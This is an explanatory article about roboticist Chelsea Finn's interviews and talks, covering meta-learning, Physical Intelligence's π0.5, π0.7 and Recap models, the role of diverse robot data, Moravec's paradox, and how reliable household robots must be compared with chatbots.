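# Chelsea Finn's public interviews and talks on robot learning, generalization and AI risk

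## Who is Chelsea Finn, and what problem do her talks address?

Chelsea Finn is an American computer scientist who works on robot learning, a branch of robotics in which machines learn skills from data instead of following hand-written instructions. She is an assistant professor at Stanford University and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose software for controlling robots. Since 2017 she has explained her field in podcasts, conference keynotes and press interviews. In many of them she returns to the problem that a robot can master a task in the laboratory and then fail at it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

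### Career

Finn considered biology and aerospace, among other fields, before she settled on computer science. In *Andrew Ng and Chelsea Finn on AI and Robotics*, an interview at Stanford with Ng, a machine-learning researcher, she said she chose engineering because she liked puzzles. She earned her bachelor's degree at MIT in 2014 and her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, under Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine. Her thesis, *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, won the Association for Computing Machinery's award for the best doctoral dissertation in computing.

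"Learning to learn", or meta-learning, is for cases where a machine has only a few examples of a new task. Ordinary training starts a neural network from random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and needs a great many examples. The method that Finn published with Abbeel and Levine in 2017 searches for a better starting point. Call the shared starting parameters θ, and let Lᵢ measure the network's error on practice task i. The procedure takes a small corrective step for each task:

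θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The procedure then adjusts θ itself to reduce the total error *after* those steps, Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′). The resulting network may do none of the practice tasks well without further training, but a few examples can make it good at a new one. The new task has to resemble the practice tasks, though, and Finn has worked ever since on how far a robot's situation can differ from its past experience. According to TIME's *Chelsea Finn* (2026), a profile for the magazine's list of influential people in AI, other works have cited the 2017 paper more than 20,000 times.

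According to her curriculum vitae, Finn was a research scientist at Google from 2018 to 2024, joined the Stanford faculty in 2019 and co-founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. At Google she worked in the Google Brain group, which later became part of Google DeepMind. Her Stanford laboratory, IRIS, studies how intelligence can come out of robots' interaction with the world at large scale. The other founders of Physical Intelligence include Levine, her former adviser; Karol Hausman, the chief executive, who came from Google DeepMind; and Lachy Groom, a former executive at the payments company Stripe, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

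Finn told TIME that the company wants to build one model that can do "any task in any environment on any robot." Physical Intelligence (2026) explained the commercial idea by comparing robotics with software. A developer who wants an app to handle language can rent an existing language model and build on it, but one who wants a robot to pack boxes must assemble most of the system from scratch. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that the company raised $600 million in November 2025 and by October 2026 was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion, while it still had no revenue.

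Finn's own page, *Chelsea Finn*, lists her as a current co-founder of the company, as does her faculty page at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), also titled *Chelsea Finn*. TIME used the same title for her in August 2026. At least one online biography puts her work there in the past tense, which appears to be a mistake. Her role at the company matters to readers of her interviews because until 2024 she spoke as an academic and a Google researcher, and since then she has also had a stake in a company that is betting on the approach she recommends.

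### The talks and interviews

Finn told TIME, "The other co-founders talk to the people, and I talk to the robots." She has also given many public talks and interviews, though the written records of them vary in quality.

The podcasts begin in June 2017, when Finn was still a doctoral student. TWIML AI's *Robotic Perception and Control with Chelsea Finn* (2017) provides a summary of that recording but no transcript. Imbue's *Chelsea Finn, Stanford* (2022), published by the company behind the podcast Generally Intelligent, includes a few substantial passages in her own words from the November 2022 episode. In *Shaping the World of Robotics with Chelsea Finn*, an episode of Gradient Dissent, Biewald (2024) talked with her for almost 54 minutes about topics including robots that cook shrimp and the limits of simulation. No Priors' *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence’s Cofounder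 Chelsea Finn* (2025) lasts 35 minutes and covers open and closed robot software and the comparison with self-driving cars. The show notes for these two episodes give the topics but not her wording. She was also a guest on What's Your Problem? in 2025. The conversation with Ng has a transcript, and Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* is a lightly edited written Q&A. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, produced it for AI2050, a fellowship programme to which Finn belongs.

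Her academic talks are more numerous. The curriculum vitae has nearly forty titles from 2015 to 2024, and the three big keynotes of recent years are these:

- *Why Robots Should Learn in the Real World*, at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2023
- *Amending Moravec's Paradox: What's Hard in Robotics in the Age of Modern Machine Learning*, at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in November 2023
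- *What Robots Have Taught Me About Machine Learning*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024

Seungchan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University attended Finn's CoRL keynote and published detailed notes on it in *Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) 2023 Note* (2023). He wrote in shorthand, so the notes are good evidence for her argument but poor evidence for her exact wording. By contrast, the listing for Finn's *Keynote 2* (2026), a talk at a workshop on memory in AI agents, has no abstract.

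She has also given two long talks for Y Combinator, the start-up investor. Y Combinator's *Chelsea Finn* (2025) is a recording from its AI Startup School in San Francisco on 17 June 2025. The 2026 talk went online on 12 August as an hour-long video. Summify's *Chelsea Finn* (2026) is a machine-generated summary of that video. Such summaries need checking. This one includes a statistic about saunas and heart disease in its "key insights" and misspells her company's π0.7 model as "PIO7".

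Several of Finn's talk titles refer to varied or changing conditions, including *Robots that Excel in Diverse Environments* (2018), *Meta-Learning for Robustness to our Changing World* (2020) and *Distribution Shift as Underspecification* (2022). No title on the list concerns misuse or loss of control. When Finn spoke in the Beneficial AI seminar of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, her subject was software that gives feedback to students. Stanford's announcement of a public webinar, *The Frontier of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2023), describes the problem she usually addresses: today's robots do very specific tasks well in narrow, controlled settings, but cannot adjust when something new turns up.

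### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

Suppose a laboratory wants a two-armed robot to fold a shirt. A person demonstrates the movements instead of coding them, using remote control (teleoperation) to fold the shirt with the robot's arms a few hundred times. A computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. The recording pairs the sensor readings at each moment with what the arms did next.

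Imitation learning trains a neural network on these pairs. The network receives the sensor readings from one moment and outputs a movement. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to bring that movement closer to the operator's, and repeats this many times for every recorded moment. The result is a policy, a learned program that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction, into its next movements. Each movement changes the cloth, which changes the policy's next input. A small mistake can leave the shirt crumpled in a way that appears in no demonstration. The next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors can accumulate.

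Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The robot attempts the fold, a scoring rule called a reward function rates the attempt, and the algorithm makes actions that led to better results more likely. In the passages that Imbue published, Finn described three limits of an earlier experiment of this type. The researchers had supplied a reward that rose as the robot got a little closer to its goal, but robots don't get such a reward in the real world. She often had to reset the scene by hand after an attempt, as someone would have to unfold a shirt, and nobody can do that for millions of attempts. The learned skill was also specific to the objects and the scene in front of the robot.

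A skill like that breaks down when the scene changes. If the lab has used only white T-shirts on a grey table, a striped shirt on an unmade bed is a distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and what it encounters in use. Generalization means performing well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Finn told the podcast's hosts that shifts arise when a robot leaves the lab for somewhere new, and also because the world changes over time. More data of the same kind may not fix the problem, since a network can learn the wrong pattern from its examples. Finn gave Schmidt Sciences the example of a bird identification program that relies on the forest behind the bird. A shirt-folding policy might likewise learn to find the collar by its contrast with the grey table, and nobody would notice the error until the table changed.

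In 2022, Finn argued that two tasks are close together if what a model happened to learn for one also works for the other, and far apart if it does not. The distance therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so an engineer cannot tell how hard a new kitchen will be for a robot just by comparing photographs of it and the old one.

The policy described so far has been trained only on shirts. A foundation model is one large model, trained on broad data, that people use for many tasks. A vision-language-action model is a foundation model that takes images and a verbal instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs robot movements. Physical Intelligence introduced its first, π0, in October 2024. The hope is that practice with towels and cardboard boxes, on many different robots, will carry over to a shirt that none of those robots has handled.

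### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. For example, most ten-year-olds can fold a shirt and very few could debug a large computer program, but folding the shirt tends to be harder for machines. Rickard (2023), in *Moravec's Paradox*, quotes Moravec's own observation that computers could play checkers at an adult level but could not match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

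Finn explained the paradox to a general audience in a 2022 video for WIRED's "5 Levels" series, and returned to it when Schmidt Sciences asked what outsiders find surprising about machine learning. Contrary to what people expect, she said, it is easier to get a model to debug code in C++, a demanding programming language, than to get one to pick up objects reliably.

She gave two reasons. The first is that programmers have filled Stack Overflow with questions and answers about C++, but there is no comparable store of examples of how a robot should move its arms. The second is that picking things up feels simple because many years of evolution have equipped people to do it, and many other animals cannot. Moravec's explanation was also evolutionary. He thought abstract reasoning was a recent addition on top of much older skills of sensing and moving.

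Evolution accounts for the surprise, because it explains why people's sense of effort is a bad guide to how complicated a task is, but it gives engineers little to work with. Missing data is a practical obstacle that money and ingenuity might remove. Finn had already cited this obstacle in 2022, when she told the Generally Intelligent hosts that language models would not solve robotics because no Wikipedia article sets out low-level motor skills. She later became a founder of a company whose models take verbal instructions, which is consistent with this view. Text from the web can help a model connect the word "shirt" with the right object, but the model has to learn the arm movements from another source.

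During a panel at the 2023 CoRL conference, Levine offered a reason for the gap in the written record. According to Kim's notes, he argued that people use language to tell others what they don't already know. Robots don't know how it feels to move an arm, but nobody writes it down because people already know it.

In her keynote at the same conference, Finn proposed replacing the paradox with the data explanation. She asked the audience whether putting on shoes or opening the lid of a pot is harder for a robot. Most people pick the shoes, and by the traditional criteria they are right, since the task involves many joints, many steps, precise control, and materials that are difficult to simulate. Yet researchers were already making progress on shoes. The lid may be harder if the robot has to open it in any kitchen, because pots and surroundings vary so much. Her amended rule, as Kim recorded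 it, was that things are hard for machines if it is hard to get data for them. The first question to ask about an impressive demonstration is therefore what was in the training data. She also argued that her colleagues should spend less effort on elaborate methods for a single complex task and more on ways of collecting data and training that scale to many tasks, scenes, and objects.

The amendment also partly protects her from a later criticism of the original paradox. Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, contends that the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists more than it reflects fact. He disputes the link between what people find easy and what machines find hard. Finn's 2023 rule doesn't depend on that link, because it doesn't mention human effort. But unless someone can say in advance how hard the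 data will be to get, "hard to get data for" risks becoming another name for "hard".

Shuran Song, who spoke in the same keynote session, accepted that a robot can do a task if researchers can collect the data for it, but said that collecting it is not easy. By Kim's account, she told the audience that the data has to be of the right type, and that whoever records the demonstrations has to practise first, cover the whole range of the task and anticipate how the robot will fail.

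## How does she think robots will learn to work in unfamiliar places?

In Chklovski's *An Interview with Chelsea Finn* in 2018, Finn, then a doctoral student, described a robot that could screw a cap onto a bottle. It had practised with one cap and one bottle and could not apply what it had learned to a different pair. A person who can close one bottle can close nearly any other. Finn was still describing this limit in 2022, in the interview that Imbue published.

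In 2018, Finn proposed letting robots play. A robot arm pushed objects around by itself while a computer recorded camera images and the arm's movements. Finn and her colleagues then trained a neural network to predict what the camera would record next, given a starting image and a series of movements. The robot could use these predictions to look for movements that would put an object where someone wanted it. The network sometimes wrongly predicted that an object would break in two, with one part moving and the other staying put. But nobody had to reset the scene after each attempt, and the robot could practise with many different objects.

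By March 2025 Finn was relying mainly on data from real robots that people steer by remote control, which she told No Priors was Physical Intelligence's "bread and butter". She still thought a robot needs experience of its own body and of many different objects.

### Variety before quantity

Finn told the podcast that the "number one thing" for generalization was more diverse robot data, though she said it was also the boring thing. Physical Intelligence had collected the data for its first model, π0, in three buildings. The robot could fold clothes not in its training data, but otherwise it generalized very little. The text and pictures on the internet come from an enormous number of people, and Finn wanted robot data to vary in the same way. The company therefore began taking its robots to many more places. At Google, she recalled, code security rules had made it almost impossible to take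 a robot off campus.

Variety matters because a policy trained on more recordings of the same bottle cap could still depend on that cap's exact width, just as a shirt-folding policy might depend on a grey table. With recordings of fifty different caps, a policy that depends on one cap's width will make large errors on the others, and training will push it towards movements that work for all of them.

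Variety is hard to measure, so Finn looks at rough indicators such as the number of buildings or scenes. These can overstate variety, since fifty identical hotel rooms would count as fifty places.

Other kinds of data are cheaper, but Finn thinks they all have shortcomings. According to a machine-generated summary of her June 2025 talk, she argued that factory recordings are too uniform, simulations are not realistic enough, and YouTube videos don't give a robot experience with its own body. She has also explained that engineers can't exactly model the friction between the grooves of a water bottle and its cap, so a policy that closes a simulated bottle can fail on a real one.

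### Her change of view on language models

Text is another source of training data that is easy to collect, but Finn objected in 2022 that it does not record motor skills. "I don't think language is gonna help," she told Imbue's hosts. By 2025 her company was building its policies on vision-language models, which are networks already trained on pictures and text from the web.

Two Google projects that Finn worked on help to explain the change. In SayCan, a language model planned the steps of a task and a separate policy carried them out. Finn co-authored that work earlier in 2022, so she already knew that language models could help with planning, and her remark that autumn makes most sense as a claim about movement. For RT-2, announced in July 2023, Google trained a language model that also handles images to produce robot actions directly (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots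 and started a robotics boom*). Finn's favourite example from this work is a robot that can pass a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The robot's own data included no pictures of Swift, though there are plenty on the web.

The robot learns the concept "Taylor Swift" from web data and how to pick up a can from robot data. Finn's 2022 prediction was too pessimistic, because language models turned out to be useful for recognizing objects and understanding instructions. The reason she gave for it has held up better, and she repeated it on the No Priors podcast in 2025.

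### π0.5 and the hundred homes

Physical Intelligence tested this division of labour in April 2025 with a model for robots that have two arms on a wheeled base. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a paper of which Finn is a co-author, split each decision into two parts:

π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, g)

Here g is the overall command, such as "clean the kitchen", and o is what the robot senses. The model first uses both to choose a subtask s, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses s and o to choose a short series of movements, a. Pictures and text from the web can improve the choice of subtask, and recordings of quite different robots can improve the movements.

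The team had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from robot arms fixed in place in other homes, many kinds of robots in laboratories, and web data such as captioned pictures. In a second phase, the team concentrated on housework and added examples of a person talking a robot through a task step by step.

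Black and colleagues then removed parts of this mixture to find out what each contributed. Without the fixed arms' data or the laboratory data, the robot did significantly worse at household tasks. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to those tasks, but it made the robot much worse at picking out kinds of object missing from the robot data, and worse at choosing subtasks. The researchers also tried GPT-4, a language model then two years old, as the planner, and it did worst of the options they compared. These results are good evidence for Finn's revised view, since the web data helped mainly with recognizing objects and planning, while data from other robots helped with everything tested.

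Another experiment tested her claim about variety. The team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version got the same number of distinct examples, so any improvement had to come from the variety of places rather than extra data. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a version whose training included the test homes. But the variety of homes worked only in combination with data from other robots and the web. When the researchers left that data out, even training in the test homes gave much worse results.

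Finn had been more pessimistic in an earlier interview. She guessed that a robot might need data from 20 to 100 kitchens just to press a microwave button in a new one, and from thousands to make a bowl of cereal. Data from about 100 homes was enough for π0.5 to make real progress on tidying, which is harder than pressing a button, though the tests did not include making cereal.

For the most realistic test, the researchers took robots to three real homes that were not in the training data and told them to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each task took about two to five minutes, and the robots did roughly as well as in the mock homes. They had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

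On a podcast in June 2025, Finn put the model's success rate in such places at about 80%. This figure is not interchangeable with the paper's scores from the home tests, which give the approximate share of a task's steps that the robot completed. A success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. A robot that always put eight of ten dishes in the sink would score 80% on the paper's scale and have a success rate of zero.

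### π0.7 and new combinations of skills

π0.5 did familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. A year later the company tried unfamiliar chores. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, another paper with Finn among its authors, were looking for compositional generalization, which means combining known skills in new ways.

The team wanted to use almost any data they could get, including failed attempts and videos of people. Ordinary imitation learning handles this mixture badly because the policy tends to average good and bad ways of doing a task. They therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its operators ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The policy can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which can convey details that an instruction leaves out.

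In one set of tests, the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, empty the air fryer and toast a bagel. The robot data contained no examples of these tasks. Because they had several stages and took up to five minutes, a person had to coach the robot step by step with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used records of the coaching to train a planner that gave the instructions itself, and the robot did about as well without the person. The robot could do some shorter new tasks, such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan, without coaching.

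They also tested the policy on folding a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, the UR5e. The company had collected its folding data mostly on smaller, lighter arms and had none from this pair. For comparison, ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, steered them by remote control. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the policy in 80%, though the operators would presumably improve with practice. The policy gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper.

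π0.7 was also better than earlier models at following an instruction that contradicted its training data. In the recordings, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. A policy can learn that habit and ignore what anyone tells it, but π0.7 could often do the reverse on request.

The clearest support for Finn's emphasis on variety comes from a test she presented in her August 2026 talk for Y Combinator, in which the team removed a fifth of the robot data. Removing the fifth with the most varied tasks substantially reduced performance on new short tasks. The model did significantly better when the team removed a random fifth instead, though the amount of data left was the same. In a related test on laundry, adding lower-quality recordings improved the policy if they carried the labels and could make it worse if they did not.

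Ai and colleagues reported success rates that often exceeded 90% on tasks from the training data, but were between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They also acknowledged that with so much data, it is hard to be sure which tasks are new. Similar appliances appeared in the human videos and in outside datasets, so the policy may be "remixing" skills from other training examples. They argue that compositional generalization is this kind of remixing, which is a reasonable view if the user only wants the task done. The distinction between remixing and learning something new matters more for predicting failures, because a robot could do well with an air fryer and badly with an appliance unlike any in the data.

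Physical Intelligence's customers still bring their own data. In October, the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers upload recordings from their robots and adapt the latest model to their own tasks. The company says developers need much less data if they start from a general model.

### Can anyone collect enough data?

Finn admits that collecting robot data is "really hard". In an NPR report, *ChatGPT can help write an essay*, Brumfiel (2025) found other roboticists who doubt that it can be done on the necessary scale. Ken Goldberg of Berkeley said that at the current rate it would take 100,000 years to gather as much robot data as chatbots have had from the internet. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT prefers simulation, where three hours of computing can yield 100 days' worth of practice. Goldberg doesn't think this solves the problem, because no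 simulator accurately models the handling of objects.

Goldberg's figure matters most if robots need as much data as chatbots do. Finn is betting that they don't, because a policy can start from a model that has already learned concepts from the web, and because varied data teaches a robot more than repetitive data. The π0.5 results support her view for simple housework, but they don't show how much data a robot would need to do nearly everything.

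Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has given one estimate for that larger goal. In July 2026 he told a forum in Shanghai that the industry might need 100 million hours of data before robots could follow open-ended instructions and do everyday tasks out of the box, according to 董's report for a Chinese financial news site, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. He expected that much data to bring basic success rates on common tasks to 70–80%. π0.7 has reached similar rates on new tasks, but only on a short list that its developer chose.

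Matthew Johnson-Roberson of Carnegie Mellon told Brumfiel that the amount of data is not the main issue. A chatbot only has to predict the next word, while a robot has to deal with many more variables as it moves through space and time. He was not sure whether 20 hours of footage from a wearable camera could teach a robot anything sensible about moving.

### Learning from videos of people

Finn told No Priors that footage of people, an obvious way to get more data quickly, can have a lot of value but won't get a robot very far by itself. Nobody learns to hit a tennis ball well just by watching professionals, or to swim like an Olympian by watching a race. People can learn everyday tasks by watching because they already control their bodies expertly, and robots don't. She thinks video can extend a robot's own experience but can't replace it.

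In December 2025 Physical Intelligence published research, co-authored by Finn, on how its models become able to transfer skills from human videos to robots as they scale up. Levine made a compatible argument in a 2026 interview, suggesting that a model with a basic grasp of the physical world from real robot data may be better at absorbing knowledge from elsewhere, according to *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. His argument fits Finn's tennis comparison, since someone who already plays can learn a lot from watching professionals. But it makes video more important than her comparison implies, because every improvement in the robot's own training could make the existing footage more useful.

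Figure, an American company that makes human-shaped robots, is investing heavily in such footage. 机器之心 reported that people in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos of themselves doing tasks to its platform in four months. The platform was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. At that rate, it would pass Yao's 100 million hours in a little over six years. Finn doubts that such video can substitute for robot data.

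### Whether robots should look like people

Finn told No Priors that she finds humanoid robots "a little overrated". She argues that they are much harder to steer by remote control than arms on a table or a wheeled base, so each hour of work produces less data. Her company uses cheap robots that operators can control quickly. Once data is plentiful, she expects progress to depend on research, computing power and evaluation.

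Supporters of humanoids reply that people built homes, tools and workplaces for human bodies. They also argue that a robot with a similar body can copy people more directly, which would make human video easier to use. The second argument is stronger now than when Finn spoke, because companies have far more of that video. But Physical Intelligence also trains on human video, and its robots have simple grippers instead of hands.

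The shirt-folding test supports Finn's view. If a skill can move from small, cheap arms to large industrial ones, a company can collect data on whichever robot is easiest to steer. But both robots in that test had two arms and similar grippers, and a hand with fingers would be a bigger change. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, is much more critical of humanoids than Finn is. He called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

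Finn would bet on many kinds of robot, just as a kitchen has many appliances rather than one machine that cooks the whole meal. One kind might suit cooking, and a cheaper kind might suit folding clothes. Her interviewer objected that factories can make a few standard designs more cheaply than many special ones. Finn answered that robots in the supply chain might one day build whatever custom device people want, though she called all of this speculation.

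## How reliable does she think AI must be, and how should people correct it?

A robot that can do a task in an unfamiliar kitchen may still not do it reliably. Finn told the No Priors podcast in 2025 that she worried little about competitors and more that nobody would get general-purpose robots to work at all, partly because robotics leaves so little room for error.

### Why a robot needs fewer mistakes than a chatbot

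Finn begins her argument by pointing out that most successful machine-learning products, such as recommendation systems and chatbots, give their output to a person, who can check it and is usually good at the task. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can notice if it calls for a cup of salt. A robot's policy sends out new arm positions many times a second, and nobody checks them before the arm moves.

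Finn also pointed out that the difference between touching an object and just missing it is tiny, but it can decide whether the robot succeeds. If a gripper closes slightly short of a cup, the robot picks up nothing. Small errors matter less in writing, since an essay with one wrong word is still useful.

Finn concludes that robots must make far fewer mistakes than chatbots, unless they work where mistakes do little harm or where people can help. A household robot that does 20 tasks a day would fail four times a day at an 80% success rate, roughly what she reported for π0.5 in new homes. It would fail twice a day at 90% and once every five days at 99%. Someone has to notice and fix each failure, so a robot that fails four times a day could easily make more work than it saves.

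The requirement for each movement is stricter still. If a task takes 20 movements and any mistake ruins it, a robot that gets 99% of its movements right will complete only about 82% of its tasks (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). To complete 99% of its tasks, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 movements. Real robots can often retry a missed grasp, which makes the target easier to reach.

Her contrast between chatbots and robots is less sharp when a language model works as an agent and runs commands without a person approving each one, which puts it in much the same position as a robot. Some difference remains, because people can often restore a deleted file from a backup but not a broken plate.

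### The comparison with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for a machine that acts among people without constant checks. In a 2025 interview, Finn argued that household robots carry less risk of injuring anyone than these cars do, and that it is easier to take precautions in their software and hardware. For example, a laundry robot can still be useful with a light, slow arm, while a car has to be heavy and fast to do its job.

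Finn has worked on software precautions herself. *Lessons from Chelsea Finn*, an online digest of her research, lists two examples. In one project, robots learned constraints that reduced falls and dropped objects while they practised new tasks. In the other, a separate recovery policy took over when the robot was about to break a safety constraint.

According to the machine-generated summary of her August 2026 talk, Finn also cited the robotaxi company Waymo as a hopeful example because it had passed 250,000 autonomous rides a week. Waymo is good evidence that a machine can be reliable enough to work unsupervised in public. It is weaker evidence that a general-purpose robot soon will be, because a household robot has to do many jobs and handle objects in nearly all of them, while a car's one job involves avoiding contact.

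Finn's point about injuries is also weaker where the people are frail. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) of Google DeepMind imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds, hand out coffee and bring residents water for their pills. They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. They write that these mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

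Their 99% refers to movements, while Finn's refers to whole tasks. If each task took 20 movements, the care-home robot would do 500 tasks a day, and at Finn's 99% it would fail five of them. Most of those failures might be as minor as crooked sheets, but even a weak, slow arm can run a bath too hot or bring the wrong pills. A robot can usually stop safely while folding towels, but stopping could be dangerous while it is helping somebody out of bed. Finn's comparison is therefore convincing for laundry but much less so for care, where the severity of failures matters as much as their number.

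### Five items of laundry

Physical Intelligence's early work on laundry shows how far a robot can fall short of any of these targets. In her June 2025 talk for Y Combinator, Finn said that the team's first policy could fold a shirt that started flat on the table, but that when the shirts started crumpled, the success rate fell to zero and stayed there for months.

The team made progress when it borrowed a two-stage training method from language models. It first trained the policy on all its robot data, then on a smaller set of careful demonstrations that folded clothes in a consistent way. The broad data exposed the policy to many awkward situations, and the smaller set gave it one good method to follow. The robot could then fold five items in a row.

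This was a big improvement on zero, but five successes in a row is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with an 80% success rate would achieve that about one time in three.

### Learning from practice

When a policy fails in situations that its demonstrations don't cover, engineers usually look for the weak points and record more data. Reinforcement learning lets the robot find those weak points itself, but standard methods need a great many attempts. MindStudio's *How Physical Intelligence Makes Robots Reliable Enough to Trust*, an AI-drafted article about Finn's work, gives her estimate that making as many attempts at a one-minute task as are common for language models would take about 700 robot-days. That figure is correct if the number of attempts is a million.

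*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which Finn co-authored, presented a cheaper method called Recap. A robot attempts a task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot gets into trouble. In MindStudio's example, a robot picks up two cardboard boxes that are stuck together and would keep trying to fold them as one. The expert separates them and lets the robot continue.

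A mark at the end of a ten-minute attempt doesn't show which movements helped. For that, the team trained a second network, the value function, to estimate progress from the camera images and the instruction. It predicts how many steps remain until the task is done, and gives a very low score if failure looks likely. Let V be minus the predicted number of remaining steps. The advantage of what the robot did over the next n steps is then

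A = −n + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where oₜ is what the robot senses at step t. The robot takes 50 steps a second. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 steps to go, and one second later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so that second went better than expected. If the robot had undone a fold and the prediction had risen to 1,100, the advantage would have been −150.

The researchers labelled movements "positive" if their advantage was above a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. They trained the policy on all the data, with the labels as part of its input. When the robot is working, they ask the policy for positive movements. π0.7 later used quality labels in a similar way.

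Recap always gave the expert's corrections a positive label. But Amin and colleagues did not expect corrections alone to be enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even experts are inconsistent. An expert also can't easily make the policy a little faster or smoother. In Recap, people mainly fix the large mistakes, and the robot improves the rest through practice.

The team tested the method on folding laundry, making a double espresso and assembling cardboard boxes, all with time limits. Compared with a version that learned each task only from demonstrations, the final policy more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and the hardest laundry task, and roughly halved the failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the laundry test with varied garments, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts.

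The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, the team collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster. For boxes, the team collected 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with an expert's help in each round. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove one specific fault, which was that the policy sometimes folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position that often led to this fault, and counted only folds with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the success rate was 97%. This is the paper's closest result to 99%, and it came from one shirt in one starting position.

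Recap still needs people to mark the attempts, step in when something goes wrong and reset the scene, which Finn had already described as a limit of her experiments in 2022. Outside the company, *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method for a humanoid robot in shops, also using a value function and human corrections.

### How close robots are to 99%

Long runs without interruption are the most impressive evidence for the company's progress. Its robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in a new home for more than two. TIME's profile of Finn mentions a run of 59 chocolate boxes. At first, this record seems to contradict the paper, which gives success rates of about 90% for folding a box and for labelling it. If each box had a 90% chance of success, a run of 59 would happen about once in 500 tries.

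The time limit is the likely explanation. Most failures in the box test happened because the robot took more than ten minutes, and taking that long on a box doesn't interrupt a run. A company also chooses which runs to publicize. A tester would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a success rate is above 99%. At ten minutes each, those attempts would take 50 hours.

Customers' results are useful because the robots are doing paid work. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published a report from Ultra, a warehouse-robot company, that a robot packed orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That may be commercially worthwhile in a warehouse with staff nearby, but few households would accept it. At Weave, another customer, adding the company's own data to the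 training mixture reduced missed grasps by 42% and halved interventions.

The customers have different problems, and Physical Intelligence mentioned an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. The customers all improve their robots in much the same way, by recording demonstrations, training a model, testing it and using the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, which makes two-armed robots, needed four days of this process to get one to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Some customers also had trouble with their network connections, because the models run on remote computers.

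Robot hardware also fails, and further training of the policy can't fix a broken motor. In an undated clip that the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 summarized, Finn said that even simple robot arms often break down, and that a single experiment with a humanoid can need two or three people to keep it running.

In August 2026, nine months after the Recap results, Finn told TIME that reaching a 99% success rate is "not a solved problem."

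### Correcting a model in words

Recap needs an expert with remote-control equipment. Finn has also looked for corrections that almost anyone could make, starting with image classifiers, which are simpler than robots. Her example is the bird identification program that relies on the forest behind the bird. Relying on the background works for most of the training photographs, so the error shows up only when a forest bird is photographed somewhere else.

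The standard solution is to collect more photographs or label the background in each one. Finn told Schmidt Sciences that she wanted people to be able to tell the model to ignore trees, and for that one instruction to change every prediction that depended on them. She compared this to a teacher explaining a misconception to a student.

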